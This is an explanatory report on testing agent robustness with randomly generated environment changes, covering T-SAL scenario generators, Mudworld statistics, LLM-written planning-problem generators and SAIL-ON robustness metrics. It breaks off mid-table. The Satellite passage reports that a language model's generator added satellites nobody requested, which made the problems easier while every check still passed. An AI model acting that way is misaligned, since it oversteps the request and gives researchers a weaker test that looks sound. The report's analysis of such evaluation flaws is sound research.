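# Randomly Generated Environment Perturbations as Tests of Agent Robustness, and the Reproducibility of Such Studies

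## What is an environment perturbation, and why generate it at random?

An environment perturbation is a specified change to the world in which an artificial agent acts. A researcher measures the agent's performance in the original world and again in the altered one. The agent is robust to the change if it keeps most of its performance, or regains it after some experience of the altered world. Researchers also call such a change an environment transformation or a novelty.

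Researchers run these tests because an agent's competence depends on assumptions about its surroundings that can stop holding. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water. In a new region, it may meet kelp that fouls its propellers, currents that drag it off course and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Researchers have few chances to stage such surprises at sea, so they build simulated worlds and change those.

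### Cart-pole and the basic vocabulary

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, defines an agent as an entity that carries out actions that affect its environment over time. The agents in this report are programs, and a small control problem called cart-pole illustrates how researchers test them. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. At every step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole upright.

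Farama Foundation's documentation page *Cart Pole* describes the standard version, which is part of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns one point per step. Each run, called an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

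The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, by Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to its next action. A crude policy for cart-pole is to push towards whichever side the pole is leaning.

The environment is everything outside the agent, and it has two parts. The domain is the set of rules, which consists of the object types, actions, events and continuous processes, such as the swing of the pole in cart-pole. A scenario is one starting state and the performance function that scores the agent. In standard cart-pole, the software draws each of the four starting values uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, so starting states vary slightly between episodes. A scenario generator is a specification for drawing starting states in this way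 and calculating performance. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) made this division in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* and built a formal language around it, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL).

The agent observes only four numbers. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) lists what they leave out, including gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the length of the pole (1.0) and the force of a push (10.0). If someone alters one of these between episodes, the agent can detect the change only from how the cart and pole move.

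### Changing the rules, the starting states or the sensors

Molineaux and colleagues enlarge cart-pole with extra carts and with blocks that move along the track, which gives them more to change. One of their perturbations gives the agent a limited push budget. It adds a line to the description of the push action that reduces the budget by the force of the push. That line alone would not affect play, because the agent could keep pushing after the budget fell below zero. The perturbation therefore also creates the budget as a new quantity in the domain, sets it to 100 at the start, and lets the agent push only while the budget exceeds the force. At the example's default force of 1, the agent gets 99 pushes. A policy that pushed at every step, as the standard game requires, would use them up in under a fifth of a 500-step episode.

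This is a rule change, because the push action now works differently. It also includes a small scenario change, because the scenario generator sets the starting value of 100.

A pure scenario change does not alter any of the environment's rules. In the original environment, the scenario generator randomly gives each block a starting velocity of 1 or −1, where the sign indicates direction. The perturbation changes these values to 2 and −2, so the blocks start every episode at twice their original speed. The blocks' laws of motion and the carts' response to pushes stay the same.

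The category a change belongs to depends partly on how the environment is written. For example, doubling gravity is a rule change if gravity is a constant in the equation for the swinging pole, but a scenario change if the scenario generator supplies gravity as a starting value. The pole falls identically in both cases. Molineaux and colleagues concede that such design choices affect how a change is represented, and that some changes have moved from one category of novelty to another as a result. To identify a perturbation, a reader therefore needs the text of the environment it modifies as well as its name.

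Sensor noise differs from an environment perturbation because it leaves the world itself unchanged. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from reward, makes this distinction explicit with an observation-disruptor, a module between the environment and the agent. The module receives the true state *s* and passes the agent a distorted state *D*(*s*). The agent chooses its action based on the distorted state, but the environment applies that action to the true one. Boult and colleagues use the term "faux novelty" for cases in which the observation is new but the world is not. A transmission glitch in an image of a familiar, static scene would be an example.

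In cart-pole, for example, an agent that reads the pole's angle with a random error of one degree still faces the same gravity and the same pushes, and better filtering of its readings would help it. But under a push budget, the agent can fail even with perfect readings unless it changes its policy.

Sources differ on whether changes in observability count as changes to the environment. Dannenhauer and colleagues' definition of a transformation includes changes to what the environment lets an agent observe, and Langley counts new blind spots among the ways a world can change. T-SAL cannot express either. Molineaux and colleagues call this a known failing and give the example of a robot that gains or loses awareness of its location through a GPS sensor. The budget example has the same gap, because the notation does not specify whether the agent can see how much of its budget is left. Two laboratories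 could therefore implement the same written change and give their agents quite different problems.

### The case for drawing changes at random

The formal work starts from Langley's 2020 paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. He argued that progress required a theory of environmental change, with one formalism for describing environments and another for the transformations that turn one environment into the next. His argument rests on an old view of learning as a search through a space of models. If an agent has to search for a description of its altered world, a researcher needs to know which operations can produce altered worlds. Langley sketched the ingredients (space and time, structures, processes, constraints) but did not provide a notation. He also wanted simulators that read configuration files, where researchers would specify the types of object, the distributions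 of their attributes and the parameters of each process. Molineaux and colleagues offer T-SAL as a theory of the kind he asked for.

In practice, however, experts usually built each test by hand for a single simulated world, so a change written for a Monopoly simulator could not be used in a grid world. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning, compares several such efforts against an eight-level scale of changes that runs from new objects to new events. The scale comes from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on AI systems that must act in novel situations. GNOME, the Monopoly simulator, and NovelGridworlds, which imitates Minecraft, each cover the first three levels, and NovGrid covers two. Hand-built tests can cover more levels, and *NovPhy* itself combines its scenarios with changes from all eight, but each addition takes an expert's time.

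Dannenhauer and colleagues describe creating perturbations by hand as "time consuming and biased". The bias is the more serious problem, because the test is meant to measure how an agent copes with changes nobody anticipated, and a designer can include only those that come to mind. Their alternative is a program that samples from a space of changes too large for anyone to list.

Some evidence suggests that specialists misjudge which changes matter, even in a world as small as cart-pole. Boult and colleagues wrote an agent that simulates both possible pushes and takes the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. They then tested it in worlds whose physics differed from its simulation. The agent's predictions of the next state grew worse as the true push force moved away from the value it assumed, but its reward hardly fell. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force didn't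 affect performance, which surprised the researchers. Performance collapsed only at the extremes, when a push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to throw the pole straight out of bounds. However, a steady horizontal force on the cart reduced performance substantially, and stronger forces reduced it more.

A hand-picked list of changes for a richer world will probably include many harmless ones and miss some harmful ones. The finding is also a reason to avoid careless random drawing, since a generator might double gravity in cart-pole, which is a genuine perturbation but a very poor test.

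Developers who know which changes are on a list can also prepare for them by training an agent on those changes or, with less effort, writing a special case for each. Agents could also anticipate changes from their timing, so Langley thought it desirable to introduce them at random intervals. He advised averaging over tens of trials because a single long run is unreliable evidence.

Random generation does not remove human choice. Boult and colleagues correctly argue that any generative theory of novelty must be incomplete, because a set of defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them is, by definition, a closed world. Dannenhauer and colleagues' generator can select changes without bias, as they claim, only relative to the operations on their list, since it cannot produce a change that the list cannot express. A hand-made test is also closed, and it covers far fewer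 changes. When the space of changes is written down, critics can at least read it and point out what is missing.

It also makes the test controlled, meaning that the author specifies the space of possible changes, the probability of each, and the draws themselves. In the doubled-speed example, three blocks each start at 2 or −2, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of starting velocities. If both directions are equally likely, each combination has a probability of one in eight. A seed, the number that fixes the sequence a random number generator produces, then determines which combination a given episode uses. If the seed is recorded, a researcher can give two agents the same starting state or recreate it a year later. If the author published the two velocities but not their probabilities, and an agent failed whenever all three blocks moved left, nobody else could tell whether that case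 was common or rare.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means that another group reruns a study with the original materials, including the same code and seeds. Replication means that another group redraws or rebuilds the test from its specification and checks whether the finding holds. A successful reproduction confirms that the published materials produce the published numbers, but it cannot show whether the finding depended on a lucky set of draws, because it reuses those draws.

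The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of the research in computing, also uses these two words on the badges it awards to papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the authors' own artifacts (software, scripts and data), and "replicated" when the group obtains it with artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM previously used the two words the other way round and swapped them after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, so that computing would match the wider scientific community. Badges from before the middle of May 2020 keep the old meanings.

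The definition of replication given above and ACM's scheme can disagree about randomly generated tests. Suppose a second group runs the original generator with a new seed and tests the agent in the new environments. This is a replication in the sense given above, because nobody has run this particular test before. ACM's scheme would probably class it as a reproduction, because the group relied on the original software. The artifact guidelines of FSE, a software-engineering conference, similarly give one badge to results that others reach "using, in part" the original artifacts and another to results that others reach without them. A group that wrote its own generator from the published specification would be replicating the study under either definition.

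The value of a randomly generated test then depends on whether it is fair, meaning that the same change poses a comparable problem to agents that perceive, act and learn differently. It also depends on whether people who did not help build the test can rerun it and reach the same conclusion.

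## How does a scenario generator produce starting states?

A scenario generator in T-SAL has six parts, five that determine the starting state and one that calculates the score. It deals mostly with fluents, which are properties of the world that can change, such as a cart's velocity or a block's position.

### The six parts and their order

*Fixed facts* are fluent values that are the same in every scenario, such as which agent controls which cart. *Defaults* supply a value wherever nothing more specific applies. Molineaux and colleagues, for example, give every pole in their enlarged version of cart-pole a default angle of 0.1.

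An *object generator* creates the objects of a scenario, such as five blocks or a random number of them. A *value generator* produces values without attaching them to anything. It might draw a real number between −20 and 20, toss a biased coin or list the integers from 1 to 6. A *fluent generator* attaches such values to objects. To place the blocks, it takes a new position from the value generator for each block in turn. The *performance calculation* is a formula that gives the score of whichever agent is named in it.

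A program assembles the starting state in four steps:

1. It creates a new state that contains the defaults.
2. It draws the objects from each object generator.
3. It draws fluent values from each fluent generator, which calls on value generators as needed.
4. It adds the fixed facts, which overwrite any generated or default value for the same property of the same object.

Fixed facts override generated values, and generated values override defaults. This order can cancel a perturbation without warning. Suppose a fixed fact places cart 1 at position 0, and a researcher adds a fluent generator that places the carts randomly between −20 and 20. Cart 1 will still start at 0 in every scenario.

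If a fluent generator misses a block, a default value can hide the mistake by making the scenario look complete. T-SAL's formal rules require a default for every function, but the example state for cart-pole has none for the positions of carts and blocks. Molineaux and colleagues explain there that a function without a default needs an explicit value for every object. Omitting the default seems safer for positions, because a missing value would show up as an error.

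### The six scenario changes

Molineaux and colleagues announce five types of scenario change, but they list six names and define all six.

| Scenario change | Effect |
|---|---|
| AddFluentValue | Sets a fixed fact |
| AddDefaultValue | Sets the default for a function |
| AddObjectGenerator | Adds or replaces a source of objects |
| AddValueGenerator | Adds or replaces a source of values |
| AddFluentGenerator | Adds or replaces the rule that gives a property its starting values |
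| ReplacePerformanceCalculation | Replaces the scoring formula |

The last of these appears in their list as AddPerformanceCalculation. A new generator replaces any existing one with the same name, and generators that referred to the old one then use the new one, so a single line can change a large part of the starting state.

None of the six changes deletes anything. This matters little for objects, because a researcher can replace an object generator with one that returns no objects. But while a later change can give a fixed fact a different value, it cannot make the generator choose that property at random again.

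Five of the six printed definitions also mistakenly return a scenario generator without its performance calculation. Taken literally, they mean that changing the blocks' starting speed would also remove the score. The calculation is obviously meant to be kept, so anyone implementing the definitions has to depart from the text.

### Mudworld in numbers

The most complete example is Mudworld, in which mud slows six rovers as they travel to destinations on a 6×6 grid. Molineaux and colleagues build its scenario generator from seventeen scenario changes.

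Each of the 36 cells is muddy with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The expected number of muddy cells is 36 × 0.3 = 10.8, with a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.75. About four in five scenarios have 8 to 14 muddy cells.

The speed of a rover in mud comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, where 0.5 means half speed. Zero lies 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so about 0.6% of draws are negative. Another 0.6% exceed 1, which means that mud makes the rovers faster. A set of 100 scenarios has a 46% chance of including at least one negative speed, which might make the rovers drive backwards in one simulator and cause an error in another.

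For the journeys, a value generator draws four integers from 1 to 6 as the coordinates of a start (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a destination (*x*₂, *y*₂). It keeps them only if

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| + |*y*₁ − *y*₂| < 4.

There are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible pairs of start and destination. In 36 of them the two are the same, so the rover has already arrived. Another 120 pairs are one move apart, 196 are two and 232 are three. These 584 pairs, or 45% of the total, satisfy the formula. When six journeys are drawn independently from them, about 32% of scenarios contain at least one rover that starts at its destination.

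The accompanying prose describes the destinations as "within four cell moves", which would normally include a distance of exactly four, but the formula allows at most three. A programmer who worked from the prose would accept 816 pairs, including 232 (28%) at distance four that the printed formula would never produce.

Both versions differ from the experiment that introduced this world. Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, studied an agent that did not know mud would slow it and had to learn this from surprises. They used one robot, a 40% chance of mud, and starts and destinations *at least* four steps apart.

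| | 2014 experiment | T-SAL prose | T-SAL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mud in a cell | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected muddy cells | 14.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Permitted distance | 4 or more | 4 or less | 3 or less |
| Permitted pairs, of 1,296 | 712 | 816 | 584 |
| Mean distance, if pairs are equally likely | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The formula accepts exactly the 584 pairs that the original experiment excluded, so someone who used the T-SAL code to repeat the 2014 study would test none of the journeys that the original could have contained. The short journeys would also be a weaker test of the same skill, because an agent that has learned about mud benefits by choosing a drier route, and no detour is worthwhile when the rover is one move from its destination.

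### Rejection sampling and dependence between draws

Mudworld enforces its distance condition by *rejection sampling*, in which the program draws a candidate, tests it and draws again until one passes. This doesn't change the relative probabilities of the acceptable candidates. All 1,296 pairs are equally likely to be drawn, so the 584 that pass the test are equally likely to be selected.

The program tests each pair separately. At an acceptance rate of 45%, it needs 2.2 attempts per pair on average, or about 13 for six rovers. If it drew all six pairs together and started over whenever one failed, it would produce the same distribution but need about 119 complete sets on average. T-SAL's filter has no limit on the number of attempts, so it would run forever if no candidate could meet its condition.

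Scenic, a programming language for generating scenes such as road traffic, expresses such conditions as "require" statements, which every sampled scene must satisfy (*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, 2021). *Scenic* (2018) also describes soft requirements, which the program enforces only with a stated probability. In Mudworld, a soft requirement could make most journeys short and still allow a few long ones.

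A filter also creates dependence between quantities that were independent before. In Mudworld, a rover's start now depends on its destination, as intended. Less obviously, starts are no longer uniformly distributed. A corner cell has 10 cells within three moves, counting itself, while each of the four central cells has 23, so rovers start in any given central cell 2.3 times as often as in a given corner.

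Another programmer might first draw the start uniformly and then choose a destination from the nearby cells. This would satisfy the same distance rule, but a corner cell would be as likely a start as a central one. Because the rule determines which scenarios are permitted but not how often each occurs, a replication also needs the sampling procedure.

The six journeys are independent of one another, with the result that two or more rovers start in the same cell in over a third of scenarios. The description does not specify whether rovers may share a cell. All six do share one draw of the speed in mud, so a scenario with six rovers provides only one observation of how an agent copes with unusually slow mud. (How a program takes its draws from a stream of random numbers is a separate source of disagreement between studies.)

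### Does the printed code keep each rover's coordinates together?

The Mudworld code stores six accepted journeys in a fixed list. Three fluent generators then assign parts of these journeys to the rovers, with one setting the starting *x* coordinates, one the starting *y* coordinates and one the destinations. A rover gets a consistent journey only if all three generators process the rovers in the same order.

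The code refers to the rovers as "Robot", which is the name of a type, not a value generator. The intended generator could be either of two defined a few lines earlier, but neither works.

One of them, RandRobot, returns all six rovers in a new random order each time a fluent generator calls it, so a rover can get its *x* coordinate from one journey, its *y* coordinate from another and its destination from a third. The chance that a given rover gets all three from the same journey is 1 in 36, and the chance that all six rovers do is 1 in 518,400. The distance condition applied to the original journeys, so it no longer holds. About 43% of rovers would end up four or more moves from their destination.

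The other candidate, RobotG, returns one randomly chosen rover per call and can return the same rover more than once. Six calls would select four different rovers on average, leaving the other two at the default *x* coordinate. All six would each receive their own coordinate only 1.5% of the time.

A one-line change would fix this problem by wrapping RandRobot in NEWSET, a T-SAL function that draws a sequence once and returns it on every later call. All three fluent generators would then use the same order, and the coordinates would stay together. But the definition of NEWSET does not specify when the stored sequence expires. If it lasted beyond one scenario, the rovers would make the same six journeys in every scenario of the test. A reader cannot settle this by running the code because, as Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge, T-SAL does not yet have a complete semantics for simulation.

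### Legal scenarios and solvable scenarios

T-SAL includes formal rules for what counts as a legal environment. Fixed facts, defaults and generated fluents must have the right number of arguments and values of the right type. Every function needs a default. The performance calculation must produce a real number and refer only to things that exist in the domain.

The seventeen Mudworld changes don't include defaults or a performance calculation, so they produce a legal environment only if something else adds these. Even then, the rules would allow a rover that starts at its destination, and a negative speed in mud, since a negative number is still a real number.

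The rules also do not check whether a scenario is solvable, meaning that some sequence of actions achieves the task. T-SAL replaced goals with a score to maximise, so a researcher who wanted to check this would first have to choose a score that counts as success. Unsolvable scenarios weaken a robustness test because they lower every agent's score without revealing anything about the agents.

PDDL, the standard language for planning problems and the model for T-SAL, has a similar gap. It describes the actions of a domain, but *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) points out that PDDL places no formal constraints on initial states and goals. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the PDDL file doesn't rule out a block that sits on itself. Researchers have relied on hand-written generators to avoid such states, but these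 usually cover only some of the possible problems.

### Generators written by language models

Language models can now write these programs, and other software can check their output. In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), Müller, Rudolph and colleagues start from an existing generator for a planning domain. The researcher writes a condition in first-order logic, for example that all blocks begin on the table and must end in a single tower. A language model then rewrites the generator so that it produces only problems that meet the condition.

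A test program draws 50 problems for each size from 10 to 60 objects and checks each one for crashes, timeouts, unreadable files and the wrong number of objects. It also rejects problems whose goal is contradictory or already achieved. Z3, an automated theorem prover, checks the researcher's condition. The language model receives the error messages and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

With GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, the method produced generators with no detected errors for all three domains tested. Transport, where trucks deliver packages, took one round and 12 minutes. Blocksworld took three rounds and 21 minutes. Satellite, where satellites must take a set of images, took three rounds and 6 minutes.

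The solvability check catches only some unsolvable problems. It uses a planning heuristic that considers an easier version of each problem, in which actions never undo or use up anything. If the easier version has no solution, neither does the real problem, but an unsolvable problem can still pass the check. Suppose a mechanic must tighten two loose nuts with one spanner that breaks after a single use. In the easier version the spanner never breaks, so the problem passes.

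A proof can show that every problem in a class is solvable. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the researcher specifies what makes a problem valid and a language model writes a general plan for the domain. The model must then prove that the plan is correct for all valid problems, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. If the proof succeeds, every valid problem has a solution, so individual draws need no solvability test. However, the guarantee depends on the researcher writing the constraints correctly, and a general plan is hard to find for some domains.

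Müller and colleagues report two weaknesses in the workshop version. First, the tests did not check legality, so a generator that left blocks floating in the air could have passed, although they observed no such case. The second weakness affected a result for Satellite, where they asked only that at least one satellite start with an instrument switched on. The model's generator met this condition in every problem, but it also added a suitable satellite for every image the problem required. This unrequested addition narrowed the distribution and made the problems much easier.

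*Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, September 2026) is a follow-up that addresses both points. The language model writes each generator from scratch. The researcher supplies legality tests, which stay the same for a domain, and optional conditions that select a subset of the legal problems. The model also receives statistics on how varied the problems it generates are. Finally, the system selects the most diverse of the generators that produced the most valid problems.

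For each of ten domains, the method found a generator in ten minutes whose 200 test problems all passed, both with and without a subset condition. The language models cost about $4 in total. The 100% pass rate partly reflects selection, because the system keeps whichever generator did best on these tests. The solvability check also has the same blind spot as before. In use, the system tests every new problem and returns nothing if one fails.

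The generators were also much faster than two earlier automatic methods. Grundke, Helmert and Röger used a logic solver to find legal problems directly. On medium-sized problems, with 236 objects on average, their method took 43 hours and produced fewer than half of the problems requested, while the new generators produced all of them in two minutes. NeSIG, a reinforcement-learning system, needed two to six days of training per domain, but it was designed to find difficult problems, which the new method does not try to do. Subset conditions remain a problem at large sizes. For Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, the constrained generator produced only 43% of the hardest set.

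Without subset conditions, the new generators produced more diverse problems than the hand-written ones from the 2023 International Planning Competition in six of the ten domains. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, diversity fell by 42%, partly because the generator only ever created one robot, although all of its test problems were valid. A robustness test based on this generator would not show how an agent copes with several robots, and a pass rate of 100% would not reveal this gap. Despite its errors, T-SAL has an advantage here because its specification includes the probabilities. With a generator written by a language model, a reader has to work them out from the code or estimate them from samples.

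The choice of distribution can also change the result of a comparison. Müller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 mini as planners in Transport. On the unrestricted problems, both models' success rates fell quickly to nearly zero as the problems grew. The researchers then restricted the generator to problems with one package, a destination one or two roads away and a vehicle already at the package's location. Such a problem takes three or four actions to solve, however many irrelevant trucks and roads it contains. On these problems GPT-5.4 mini succeeded more than 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano less than half the time, a difference that was not visible on the large unrestricted problems.

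## How is an agent's performance scored before and after a change?

A performance function gives an agent a score. Measuring robustness requires comparing at least one score from before the change with at least one from after, and some measures also use another agent's scores.

The phrase "agent-relative" can mean two things. In T-SAL, the scoring formula contains a placeholder for an agent, which a researcher fills in to get that agent's score. In SAIL-ON, evaluators compared an agent's score with that of a baseline agent that had no means of handling perturbations. Only the SAIL-ON score depends on how another agent performed, so it changes with the choice of baseline.

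### One formula for every agent

Molineaux and colleagues write the placeholder as ?AG and require it to be the only free variable, meaning the only blank left to fill in. Higher scores are always better. In their cart-pole example, the score is the negative sum of the squared angles of all the poles the agent controls.

Suppose agent 1 controls two carts, whose poles lean by 0.1 and 0.2, and agent 2 controls one cart, whose pole leans the other way by −0.3. Their scores are:

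- Agent 1: −(0.1² + 0.2²) = −0.05
- Agent 2: −(−0.3)² = −0.09

Agent 1 does better, and an agent with perfectly upright poles would score 0.

The printed code calculates something else, because it multiplies only one number, the pole's angle, although T-SAL's own definition of a calculation requires two. In Lisp, whose notation T-SAL resembles, multiplying a single number returns that number. If T-SAL does the same, the angles are not squared, so agent 1 scores −0.3 and agent 2 scores +0.3, which reverses their order. An agent that maximised this score would let its pole fall over in the negative direction. Writing the angle twice in the multiplication would square it and correct the score.

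The corrected version penalizes an agent for controlling more carts, because it sums over the agent's poles. An agent with two poles leaning by 0.2 scores −0.08, while an agent with one such pole scores −0.04 for balancing equally well. An agent that controls no carts scores 0, the best possible result. One of Molineaux and colleagues' perturbations is meant to let an agent switch to a nearby cart, so an agent could raise its score by abandoning a leaning pole for an upright one. T-SAL can also express an average over the agent's poles, which would remove the penalty for controlling more carts but not the reward for switching.

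The formula also measures performance at a single moment. Molineaux and colleagues assume that it works in any state, but their definition does not specify when to apply it. A pole that wobbles for 499 steps but is upright at the end gets a perfect score if the researcher scores only the final state, and a poor one if the researcher averages over the run.

### Expected performance of a policy

Dannenhauer and colleagues instead score the whole run, including every action, observation and state. The same policy can produce different runs by chance, so they define its *expected performance* as the average score over all possible runs, with each run weighted by its probability.

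The definition works step by step. If the run has reached a final state, one from which no transition leads anywhere, its expected performance is simply its score. Otherwise, the policy chooses an action, and the expected performance is

Σ *P*(next state) × *P*(observation in that state) × (expected performance from there),

where the sum covers every possible next state and observation.

In a cart-pole game with random gusts of wind, a policy might keep the pole up for all 500 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise drop it after 100 steps. If it earns one point per step, its expected performance is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 100 = 460. If a perturbation strengthens the gusts and the probability of lasting all 500 steps falls to 0.6, expected performance falls to 340. The policy loses 120 points on average, even though 60% of episodes are still expected to score 500.

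Researchers estimate this quantity by running many episodes. It is defined for a single starting state, so scoring a whole environment also requires averaging over the starting states that the scenario generator draws.

The printed formula for expected performance has a problem in games where agents take turns. Dannenhauer and colleagues assign a probability of zero to any transition made by an agent out of turn, but the formula treats every transition as one made by the agent under test. Taken literally, it gives zero as soon as an opponent has to move. A version for a game such as Monopoly would need to use the policy of whichever player has the turn.

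### SAIL-ON's two ratios

If an agent's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent may be fragile or the change may have been severe. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, report that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure the difficulty of a task in advance. A baseline agent's scores before and after the same change provide a rough gauge. The agent's 0.6 is a good result if the baseline fell from 0.8 to 0.1, but a disappointing one if the baseline fell only to 0.75.

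SAIL-ON's evaluators gave both agents a series of instances, such as games, and introduced a change partway through without announcing it. They then calculated two ratios. *Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

NRP = (agent's score after) / (baseline's score before)

An NRP of 1 means that the agent now performs as well as the baseline did in the original world. *Performance task improvement* (PTI) uses only scores from after the change:

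PTI = (agent's score after) / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

A PTI of 0.5 means that the two agents are level.

NRP is easy to mistake for the share of its performance that an agent keeps. Suppose the baseline scores 0.8 before the change.

| | Before | After | NRP | Share of own score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 92% |

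Agent A lost a third of its performance and agent B lost only 8%, but agent A has the higher NRP because it had the higher original score. NRP multiplies the share of performance an agent kept by its original score relative to the baseline, which gives 0.67 × 1.125 = 0.75 for agent A and 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69 for agent B.

Holder and colleagues write that an agent should at least match the baseline before the change, which would rule out agent B. But the same reversal can occur between agents that meet this condition. An agent that falls from 1.0 to 0.7 keeps 70% of its score and has an NRP of 0.88, while one that falls from 0.8 to 0.68 keeps 85% and has an NRP of 0.85.

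PTI has a different weakness: it depends heavily on how badly the baseline fails. If the baseline drops to zero, every agent with a positive score gets a PTI of 1, whether it wins 90% of its games or 1%. If both agents score zero, PTI is undefined. An agent that keeps a score of 0.8 through the change gets a PTI of only 0.5 if the baseline does the same.

When evaluators test agents in one environment against one baseline, and all scores are positive, the ratios NRP and PTI both rank the agents by their raw scores after the change. NRP divides each of those scores by the same number, and PTI always rises with the score. The baseline affects a ranking only when evaluators combine results from different environments.

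### The first and last tenth of a trial

SAIL-ON calculated these ratios over several periods. Overall NRP (ONRP) and overall PTI (OPTI) cover all instances after the change. Initial NRP (INRP) and initial PTI (IPTI) cover the first 10% of those instances, and asymptotic PTI (APTI) covers the last 10%.

The periods show whether an agent withstands a change or learns to cope with it. Suppose a steady agent scores 0.5 throughout, while a recovering agent improves evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The baseline scores 0.8 before the change and 0.4 after it.

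| Metric | Steady agent | Recovering agent |
|---|---|---|
| ONRP | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| INRP | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| OPTI | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| IPTI | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| APTI | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The overall scores are identical, but the recovering agent performs much worse at first and better at the end. Holder and colleagues found both kinds of robustness in the programme. Some agents' performance hardly dropped after a change because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed.

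The five metrics include no asymptotic version of NRP. The recovering agent ends at about 0.77, almost the baseline's original 0.8, but none of them shows this directly. The word "asymptotic" can also mislead, because an agent may still be improving when the trial stops.

The initial period, a tenth of the instances after the change, also varies in length because the evaluators introduced changes at different points. In a trial of 250 instances, it lasts 20 instances if the change comes after the first 50, but only 10 if the change comes after the first 150. An agent that needs 15 instances to recover would look quicker in the first case.

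### Negative scores

Both ratios require that scores be positive and that zero mean no performance at all. Accuracy and the percentage of games won, the examples Holder and colleagues give, meet these conditions, but many other scores do not. Suppose the baseline scored −10 before the change and the agent scores −20 after it. NRP is then −20 / −10 = 2, which would normally mean that the agent performs twice as well as the original baseline, even though its score is 10 points lower. If the baseline still scores −10 after the change, PTI is 0.67, which wrongly indicates that the agent outperforms the baseline.

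PTI is also misleading when the two scores have different signs. An agent that scores 5 has beaten a baseline that scores −10, but its PTI is 5 / (5 − 10) = −1. T-SAL's cart-pole function never gives a positive score, so the problem with negative scores would affect every comparison that used it with SAIL-ON's ratios. A baseline that balanced perfectly before the change would score 0 and leave NRP undefined.

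Adding a constant to every score removes the minus signs but makes NRP depend on an arbitrary number. With 30 added, the agent's −20 and the baseline's −10 become 10 and 20, and NRP is 0.5. With 100 added, they become 80 and 90, and NRP is 0.89. Researchers could instead rescale each score using stated worst and best values. Those values are also a choice, but other groups can see and reuse them.

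### Scores relative to random behaviour

Zero can be a poor reference point even when scores are positive. In standard cart-pole, for example, even random pushing earns some points. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, deal with this by subtracting the score of an agent that acts at random. NovGrid adds changes to MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent might have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It has four metrics:

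- *Resilience* is the agent's score in the changed world before it has adapted, minus a random agent's score there.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the score at which the agent finally settles, also above random.
- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of interactions with the environment that the agent needs to settle.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is its score after a single episode in the changed world.

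Balloch and colleagues demonstrated these metrics on a 6×6 grid with two keys and one door. They trained an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps, then changed which key opened the door and trained it for another 500,000. Resilience was 0.0531, so almost none of the old skill was useful. After one episode, the agent scored 0.22. Its score settled after about 300,000 steps at about 0.8, lower than before the change.

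Resilience leaves out the agent's score before the change, so despite its name it doesn't measure how much performance the agent lost. An agent that fell from 0.95 to 0.05 has the same resilience as one that scored 0.05 all along. Resilience can also fall because a random agent scores higher after the change, even if the tested agent's score stays the same. For example, if someone unlocks a door, an agent that still fetches the key might continue to score 0.9 while a random agent rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The key-fetching agent's resilience would then be 0.5, compared with 0.8 if the random agent had stayed at 0.1. Balloch and colleagues note that a random agent may benefit from such shortcuts.

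### Loss, recovery time and the cost of the new solution

In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) test agents in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the agents have to collect materials and craft a pogo stick. They measure the loss in performance as *novelty impact*, the success rate before a change minus the success rate immediately after it. They also measure the success rates before the change and after adaptation, the time the agent takes to adapt, and the difference in how long it takes to complete the task.

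The study compared two kinds of agents. A hybrid agent follows a plan and turns to reinforcement learning when an action fails, while a transfer agent continues training the network it learned in the original world. One change put a fence around the trees. Another set the crafting table on fire, so the agent had to find a bucket of water. The results below are averages for the versions without an added curiosity module.

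| | Fence, hybrid | Fence, transfer | Fire, hybrid | Fire, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
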